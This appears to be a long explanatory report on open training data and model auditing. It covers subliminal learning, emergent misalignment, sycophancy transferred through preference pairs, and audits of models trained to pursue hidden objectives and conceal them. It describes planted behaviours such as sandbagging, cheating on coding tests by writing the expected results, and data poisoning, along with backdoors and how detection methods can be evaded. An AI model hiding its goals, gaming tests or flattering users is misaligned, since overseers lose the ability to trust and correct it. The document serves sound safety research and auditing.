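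These percentages are less certain than the ZebraLogic result. In a check against human labels, the first Gemini model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. The researchers checked 100 candidates per question in each of five datasets, and at that error rate almost every question would get at least one false match. A stronger Gemini model then reviewed the accepted pairs, so the results depend heavily on how many false matches it removed.

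Ordinary filters catch few reworded questions. Ai2's filter looks for shared strings of text, so rerunning it removed only 5.83% of the CodeForces matches and 0.10% of the MBPP matches.

To measure the effect of such examples, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the ZebraLogic questions. Its accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on that half and by 6.5 points on the other half. They also added reworded questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, to fine-tuning data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how common such duplicates are. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that the model had not seen in any form. This shows that contamination could raise MuSR scores, but the researchers had found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, so it does not show that contamination raised Olmo's published score.

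### Tracing an unwanted behaviour

Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, used Dolci to investigate a safety problem. One stage of Olmo's post-training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to teach the model which kind to give. Ai2 reports that this stage improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

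Goodfire traced part of the increase to pairs in which the preferred answer helped with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. Because its researchers had the individual pairs and the checkpoints, they could change those examples, repeat the training and see whether the increase shrank. They also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change few people would have thought to test for.

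### What remains out of reach

Few people can repeat the training of a large model. Ai2 needed 21 days on 224 GPUs, the specialised chips used for training, just to extend the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter model for Olmo 3.1. Olmicro partly addresses this problem. Its smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight GPUs, although the largest still takes about a week on 16 such machines. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) saves computation by running many experiments within a single training run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, though, and some abilities appear only in larger models.

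Nobody can read all the data either. At 250 words a minute, reading 4.6 trillion tokens without a break would take about 26,000 years. People have to use search tools and samples, which are good for finding something they already suspect is there but much worse for showing that something is absent. A model can also acquire some traits from training text that shows no sign of them.

Published training data may not show how it was collected. A web address shows where a page came from, but not whether its author agreed to its use in training. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues warn in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) that text written by another model may also pass on proprietary material which that model took in by accident. Reading such text may not reveal whose work it draws on.

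### The case against releasing everything

Ai2 defends full release by pointing to what outsiders have done with it. In November 2026 Ai2 listed the Goodfire and Georgia Tech studies, along with research that found gaps in Olmo's medical knowledge and showed that model output reuses human-written text. The studies described here support this argument, especially the ZebraLogic discovery, which led Ai2 to correct its data.

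But full release can help people who want to misuse AI. Matlin and colleagues warn that tracing a model's abilities to their sources in the training data could show an attacker which data to poison, or help someone build a model with concentrated harmful skills. An attacker who has a developer's filtering code can also check whether poisoned pages would get through. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes personal information and copyrighted text in the training data easier to find.

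Olmo seems to add little danger of misuse, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can already download stronger open-weight ones. The privacy risk doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The objection would be much stronger for a model near the frontier, since its data and training code could help a hostile group build a similar model without the safeguards.

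## Subliminal learning: when reading the training data does not show what was learned

Outsiders caught the leaked puzzles in Olmo's training data because anyone who saw the text could recognise them. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on number lists written by another model picked up that model's preference for a particular animal, though nothing in the lists visibly referred to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the research in April 2026.

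### Owls in number lists

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. This is distillation, and it can produce a cheaper version of a model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, lay out the steps of the experiment for a preference for cats:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
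2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A program throws out any answer that is badly formatted or contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists. The student is the same model as the teacher, but without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the cat.

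Cloud and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 various favourite animals and trees, including owls. According to Nature Asia's press summary, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose numbers came from a teacher with no favourite. Training on number lists therefore doesn't produce the preference by itself. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

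Subliminal learning can also pass on harmful traits. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one that behaves harmfully in ways its developers did not intend. They removed numbers with negative associations from the teacher's lists, but the student still produced harmful answers.

They tried to find the trait in the data without training a model on it. They had other language models judge the lists, and they put examples into a model's prompt to see whether its answers changed. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that none of these checks detected the trait.

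### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. It covers a teacher that starts with the same weights as the student and takes one small training step.

Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights. Give both models the same input, which can be anything, and let g list how much the output changes for a small change in each weight. The two outputs then differ by about g · Δ, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training the student to close this gap moves its weights by a small multiple of (g · Δ) g. To see whether that move agrees with the teacher's, multiply the two in the same way:

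(g · Δ) g · Δ = (g · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher's training changed them by 3 and 1. For a list of numbers, g is (2, −1), so the teacher's output is higher by 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Training the student to match this output moves its weights in proportion to 5 × (2, −1) = (10, −5). The agreement is 10 × 3 − 5 × 1 = 25, which is 5². The student's second weight moved away from the teacher's, but overall the student moved towards the teacher. If the teacher's step made the teacher better at naming owls, a small enough step by the student will make the student better at it too, or at least no worse.

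A student with different starting weights has a different g. If its g were (−1, 2), the same gap would move the student by (−5, 10), and the agreement would be −5.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through the argument for a network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no meaning, all computed from the same inner layers. The teacher learns only to read digits, while the student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise and never sees a digit or a label. The student still reads digits much better than chance, because matching the extra outputs changes the shared layers.

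Li and colleagues point out that a single step does not describe full training, in which both models take many steps and their weights drift. The theorem also gives the direction in which the student moves but not how far. It doesn't directly cover the main experiment, where the teacher got its preference from a prompt and so had the same weights as the student.

### How far the effect carries between models

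In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested whether subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. They used Pythia and a version of Olmo, mostly in small sizes, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student was more likely to name the animal than every control was, and the typical increase in probability in those runs.

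| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and Olmo | 14% | 2.5 |

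The effect still appeared after every change, so shared weights are not strictly necessary, but it was usually far weaker between different models. Some of the strongest results between Pythia models came after very long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

Other researchers have found the effect fragile. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size is set by its "rank". Nief and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5 7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At the best rank, the trained model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers, but in only 12.9% when they tested it without the system prompt used in training. The untrained model named it in 8.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA.

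That conclusion now looks too strong. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a small Pythia model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites Feng, who found it at every LoRA rank after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. Results for Llama 3.1 8B conflict. Nief and colleagues found no effect, while Hadley and Gultepe trained students that named the target animal almost every time. They used 30,000 number lists instead of 10,000, which may partly explain the difference. A developer who tests for a hidden trait and finds none may have used the wrong prompt or too little data.

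### What the numbers carry

An experiment by Hadley and Gultepe suggests that much of the signal comes from accidental connections inside the model, which a reader has no way of knowing about, so even careful reading may not reveal the trait. They tested whether the numbers reflect meaningful associations, such as a cat-loving model favouring nine because people say cats have nine lives. They added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student, which should have obscured any such associations, but the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

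Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student picks up the trait by learning a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that can be added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction, such as towards cats. They found that the teacher's prompt works much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training numbers, its students picked up almost none of the preference. The explanation also accounts for why training on the numbers failed for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, since adding the vector directly to the model did not make it name those animals either. On this view, transfer between models is weak because each model represents "cat" with a different vector.

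The frequencies of the numbers carry much of the signal in some models but not in others. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in Olmo. Earlier tests on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers across the lists removed most of the effect. Even where the frequencies carry much of the signal, a person looking at a tally of the numbers wouldn't see any sign of a dog or an elephant.

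### Recovering the trait with the model's help

Running a model on the training data can reveal what was learned from it even when reading the data does not. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that makes the teacher's numbers most probable, without changing the model's weights. The teacher wrote those numbers under a particular system prompt, which should, on average, make them more probable than any other prompt would.

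Trying every prompt is impossible, so the method first adjusts a block of artificial tokens to make the numbers as probable as possible. The resulting block is unreadable, so the method puts it where the system prompt normally goes and asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. It builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping sentences that make the numbers more probable. On number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt naming the right animal. An older method that also asks the model for words did so in 17.

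For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-5.4-mini examples from the data and had it suggest prompts, scoring each attempt. It never named the animal in 20 runs. One of its best suggestions for the cat data described a strict solver of number puzzles, which reasonably fits what the lists look like.

The method also recovered the animal from lists that had barely affected the student. Two Llama models showed almost no effect under standard training but learned the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt or trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers. A publisher who tests a dataset and finds no harm therefore can't assume it will be harmless when a developer uses a different training method.

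Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to carry a hidden trait, and the recovered prompts can contain invented details. For example, one correctly described flattery but also included a judgement about carbohydrates. Their method also needs the weights of a suitable model. In the number experiments, this was the model that had written the numbers, and an outside auditor would have to know or guess which model that was. With another kind of data, they recovered traits using unrelated models, so an exact match is not always necessary.

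### Emergent misalignment

In other cases a reader can see what is wrong with the training data but would not guess how it affects the model. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

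The rate of misaligned answers can be much lower than 20%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found them in 1.8% to 5.3% of cases after training on insecure code, and none before. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) replicated the basic effect by repeating the training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, all of which became less aligned.

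*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, the researchers made one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, although a reader was less likely to object to them.

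The researchers attribute the effect to a persona, a character that the model can adopt. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many components, and looked for those that had become more active after the bad training. One of them was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. The bad advice seems to have brought out a type of character that the model could already imitate. Fine-tuning on only 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

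If that is right, the outcome depends on the model as well as the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the bad fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards, but a dataset description does not include that activity.

Datasets are usually described by subject, such as "medical", but the kind of task in the data may also be important, and a better guide to where misalignment will spread. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sport, and varied whether the model was giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising. Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task.

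A summary of the training data by source would also not show whether an entry such as a web crawl contains a few hundred harmful documents, which can be enough to alter a model.

### Agreement with the user in Olmo 3

Most of these datasets were built for experiments, but Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a related effect in data that Ai2 had used to train Olmo 3. They asked models factual questions and, when a model answered correctly, objected with messages such as "That's wrong!" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before the stage of post-training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 32% of the time after it.

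The pairs contain no examples of the model abandoning a correct answer to please the user. Only 4% of them are conversations with more than one exchange, and the user corrects a fact in 11 pairs. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples, out of about 260,000, made little difference.

The researchers traced most of the increase to the models that had written the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on only these pairs raised Olmo's rate to 35%. When the researchers kept the text identical but swapped the labels, so that training favoured the smaller model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

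They then trained 15 more models with different pairs of writers and compared the results with

ln(rate of the preferred writer ÷ rate of the rejected writer)

For the original pair this is ln(22.5), or about 3.1, and for the swapped pair it is −3.1. This number accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Some of that relationship may reflect the size of the writers, since the larger models tended to give in more. But the result shows that outsiders could have foreseen the problem by testing the two writers, even though 260,000 examples of text gave no sign of it.

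They could not do the same calculation for Tülu 3, another open post-training project, because its data do not identify which model generated each answer.

### Naming the model that wrote the data

Suppose a company publishes all 10,000 number lists from the owl experiment with the description "Lists of three-digit numbers generated by a language model, checked for format, containing no personal data or copyrighted text." The description is accurate and no data is missing, but nobody could learn from the release that the student will favour owls. If the company added "written by GPT-4.1", an auditor would know which model to investigate but still wouldn't find the preference, because ordinary GPT-4.1 doesn't have it. The company would also have to publish the system prompt to reveal it.

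A useful disclosure names the exact version of the model that generated the data, any fine-tuning it had received and the instructions it was following. For preference pairs, it also identifies who or what wrote each answer. For synthetic data, these details may be more useful than a long description of subjects and formats. The EU's template for training-data summaries includes questions about synthetic data, but developers anywhere could follow the same practice.

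Even this is not enough when the teacher writes none of the text. In some forms of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Askin and colleagues had misaligned teachers supply these probabilities for the reference answers to a set of maths problems, so the published dataset would consist of correct maths. After training on the probabilities, Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers to 21.8% of test questions on medicine and sport, up from 6.7%.

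Another test paired each of two teachers with each of two sets of answers. When the teacher was a model misaligned on medical tutoring, the student gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring questions, even though a model misaligned on sports summaries had written the text. With the roles reversed, the rate was 5.0%. The data affected how much misalignment the student picked up, but the teacher largely determined which tasks it appeared on. A developer who distils a model this way should therefore name the teacher, even if it wrote none of the text.

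Knowing the name of the model that wrote the training data helps only if someone can test that model and knows what to test for. Blank, Ying and colleagues measured how often the models that wrote their data gave in to users because they already suspected that trait. Test results may also be misleading. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears, either at the end of each document or at the beginning. The teachers were about equally biased towards bears, but passed on much less of the bias when the statement came first. Predicting what a teacher will pass on may therefore require knowing its training data as well as testing it, and closed models' training data is usually secret. Developers also can't name the models that wrote text they collected from the web if they didn't know it was machine-written.

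The data is still worth publishing. Without the individual pairs and the model from before that stage of training, nobody outside Ai2 could have swapped the labels and seen Olmo's behaviour reverse. Hu and colleagues could recover the hidden prompts only because they had the number lists. Data attribution also requires the examples, though filtering by it did not remove the problem in Olmo. Releasing files also lets researchers find errors in how those files were described. Tang and colleagues examined a published set of Pythia variants that supposedly had different starting weights, found that the weights had not come from different random seeds, and had to train their own.

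## The hidden-objective audit: what access to weights and data adds to testing

Blank, Ying and colleagues knew what to look for in Olmo, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model usually doesn't. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well people can audit a model without that knowledge. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to find out what was wrong with it.

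### How the model got its objective

Many developers train a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters, and then train the chat model to earn high scores. Reward models make mistakes that a chat model can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues created an extreme case of this problem.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages of training. In the first, the model was trained on text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford research paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring answers that tell people to see a doctor. In the second stage, post-training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide its reason for doing so.

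The model also acted on biases that it had only read about. Marks and colleagues therefore describe it as having an objective and not just 47 odd habits. It had learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour. To succeed, an auditor had to find this common cause, not just a single habit such as the chocolate.

### What the four teams had

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used behavioural tests, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only prompt the model through an API and did not find the objective.

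Behavioural tests look for odd answers to well-chosen prompts. Some also change the format of the conversation. An auditor can have the model write the user's message, as Barbero and colleagues did with Olmo, or continue raw text with no conversation markers. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes something else.

**Data search** works here much as it does for Olmo, except that the auditors used semantic search, which finds passages by meaning as well as by exact wording.

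**Sparse autoencoders** help people read a model's internal activity. At each point in a text, each layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features:

activation ≈ Σ strengthᵢ × featureᵢ

where almost all the strengths are zero. People work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. One feature in this model responded to chocolate in recipes.

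The result fits the idea that access helps, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The teams may also have differed in skill. Because three teams got the weights and the data together, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites one other human audit with a similar result. In that study, by Taylor and colleagues, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

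### Repeating the audit with AI agents

Nobody can repeat the audit with the same people, because they now know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large sample. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its data and inspect its internals. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents often stuck to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

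Data search and interpretability tools were both key to these successes, but the sparse autoencoder also depended on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked partly as an indirect way to search the data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model without its training data could train only the second kind of autoencoder.

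Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then built a tool that does not need the data, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two further copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

score = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

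The researchers' autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The researchers trained the autoencoder for the audit on general text that contained none of the invented documents.

Agents using a tool that describes a model's activations in words found the model's hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the tool's descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models.

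This is good evidence that a hidden objective can be found from the weights alone, although the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also knew from earlier work on the same model which layer to examine. At a later layer, the descriptions named individual biases but never the reward models behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model might have to train the tool on several layers to find a useful one.

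The training data could be even more useful than the new tool if the agents searched the right part of it. Agents that had only the pretraining text did better than agents that had everything, which seem to have assumed that the problem came from post-training and mostly searched there. The agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the fictitious paper almost immediately. Few real models will have a document in their training data that explains the problem so plainly.

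### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Researchers can learn little about auditing in general from a single planted objective, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a milder method for half and a tougher one for the rest.

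An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made 10 guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. None of the tools searched the training data, so the results show what access to the model adds without access to the data.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
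| Generating the user's messages, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools work without examining the model's internals, but they require control over the exact text that reaches it. Many commercial APIs add the conversation markers themselves, so an outsider may need the weights even for some tests that researchers class as "black-box".

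One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Agents using ordinary chat rarely found it, and tools that read or change activations did not help. When the helper had the models generate users' messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the agent something to test, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

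Tools that work on activations helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, agents with these tools did slightly worse than agents using ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general coding questions. A stronger agent might have made better use of the same evidence.

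People with AI assistance can do better when a model doesn't try to hide its objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This was a much easier test than the hidden-objective audit because there were only five models and none had been trained to conceal the sabotage.

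### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the developer also released the model from before fine-tuning, auditors can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and examine only what changed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and calculated

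difference = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the difference into the words it makes most likely. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model wrote, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning had changed. A model that had learned false facts about baking, for instance, began to produce baking manuals when asked for a joke.

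An agent based on GPT-5 that saw these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without the comparison did so for 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. The agent with the comparison gave a largely complete description for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it. The comparison also revealed the preference for cats in a model from the subliminal-learning experiments.

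Researchers can also subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters and tested several ways of finding them in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. The best method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and translates each into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that revealed the backdoor appeared in the top ten of a list.

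This score makes the task look easier than it is, since the researchers knew which word to look for. A real auditor would have to spot it among many lists of unrelated words. No method worked in every case, and someone who knows which method the auditor will use can train a backdoor to evade it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One trigger-search method ranked the triggers just as high in these harmless models, so its rankings reflected what a model had learned to read and did not establish that it had a backdoor. Few earlier comparisons used such a control, so some of their apparent detections may have the same explanation.

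### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

All these success rates come from models that researchers had deliberately altered, mostly by training them intensively on one subject. Minder and colleagues suspect that this narrow training makes the traces so easy to read. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its prediction error slightly by always favouring baking, and that bias shows up even on unrelated text.

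They tested this idea by mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent could reliably identify even the subject, although most of the models still learned the false facts fairly well. The broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no readable trace. The 91% figure therefore applies to narrowly fine-tuned models, such as one that a third party has adapted for a single purpose, and would be far too optimistic for a general assistant.

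Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their program searched ordinary transcripts for surprising answers, then edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, a model made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names, and renaming them should have prevented it. The researchers then showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour.

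Some of these predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in audits of fine-tuned models. None of them led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript. They almost never indicated that one had caused the other.

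Most of these behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and the tools may be more useful for something like deliberate concealment. Karvonen and colleagues still advise treating any causal claim that rests on these tools as only suggestive. For behaviours like the coding error, it is simpler and better to change the prompt, run the model 30 times and count how often the behaviour occurs, which can also be done through an API.

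### Where interpretability stands

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts together produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

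A sparse autoencoder can describe a model only in terms of the features it has learned. In the audits, the one trained on general text had features for individual biases but none for the idea that connected them. Natural language autoencoders are not limited to a fixed list, but they describe what the model represents at one point in a text, not the procedure that produces its answer. They also invent details. In one test, a description of a passage on Korean history named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, more than any single statement.

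Even so, Lindsey considers translating activations into text the most tractable approach. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor deployed models, though the team does not think them reliable enough to be the main defence. They are increasingly needed because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which does this much better than earlier Claude models.

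Some researchers are more hopeful that a network can be fully explained. The usual explanation for why single neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for this. In InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. He reports that ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, made at least 99% of them easy to interpret. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in very large language models are understandable too. If he is right, researchers could study the network directly instead of training a second one to untangle it, but they would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer.

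### What an auditor can do with the weights

A downloaded copy of a model does not change between audits, but test results can still depend on how the auditor runs it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number in their set-up, but they could not reproduce this through Anthropic's public API. The result depended on small details of how they ran the model, and an auditor with the weights can control and report such details.

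Measuring a model's internals takes computing power as well as access to the weights. The main stage of training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, although the researchers have published already trained autoencoders for several open models.

Even a correct reading of a model's activations may only suggest where a problem came from. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the other language long before the answer began, often before anything in the question hinted at that language. Anthropic's researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and then found such examples in the training data. An outsider with the weights and the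 same tool could have made the same guess, but could not have checked it without the training data.

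## The European and Californian rules on training-data summaries

Outsiders who want to check a guess about a model's training usually have neither the training data nor a full description of it. Two laws now require developers to publish at least a description. The European Union's law covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and California's covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Both laws call the description a "summary", and most arguments about them are about how detailed it must be.

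### What EU law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The Act left the format to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. After a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, the Commission published a form for developers to fill in, with a commentary, as *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

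The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the European market by then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A summary has to cover every stage of training, from pretraining through fine-tuning, and all kinds of data, whether or not they are copyrighted. It does not have to cover documents that a finished model only looks up while answering a question. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become the provider of the result describes only the data it added and names the original model.

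### The five purposes

The commentary lists five purposes, each for a different group.

| Group | What the Commission wants to make easier | Most relevant answers in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, publishers and other rights holders | Finding out what content a developer used, so that they can enforce their rights | Names of large public datasets and of the most heavily scraped websites |
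| People whose personal data a developer may have used, and consumers | Exercising their rights under data-protection and consumer law | Whether the developer trained on users' chats or on data from its other services |
| Companies that build products on the model | Judging how diverse the data are, and acting against discrimination | Languages, regions and types of content |
| Researchers | Evaluating the model's limits and the harms its data might cause | All the descriptions of sources |
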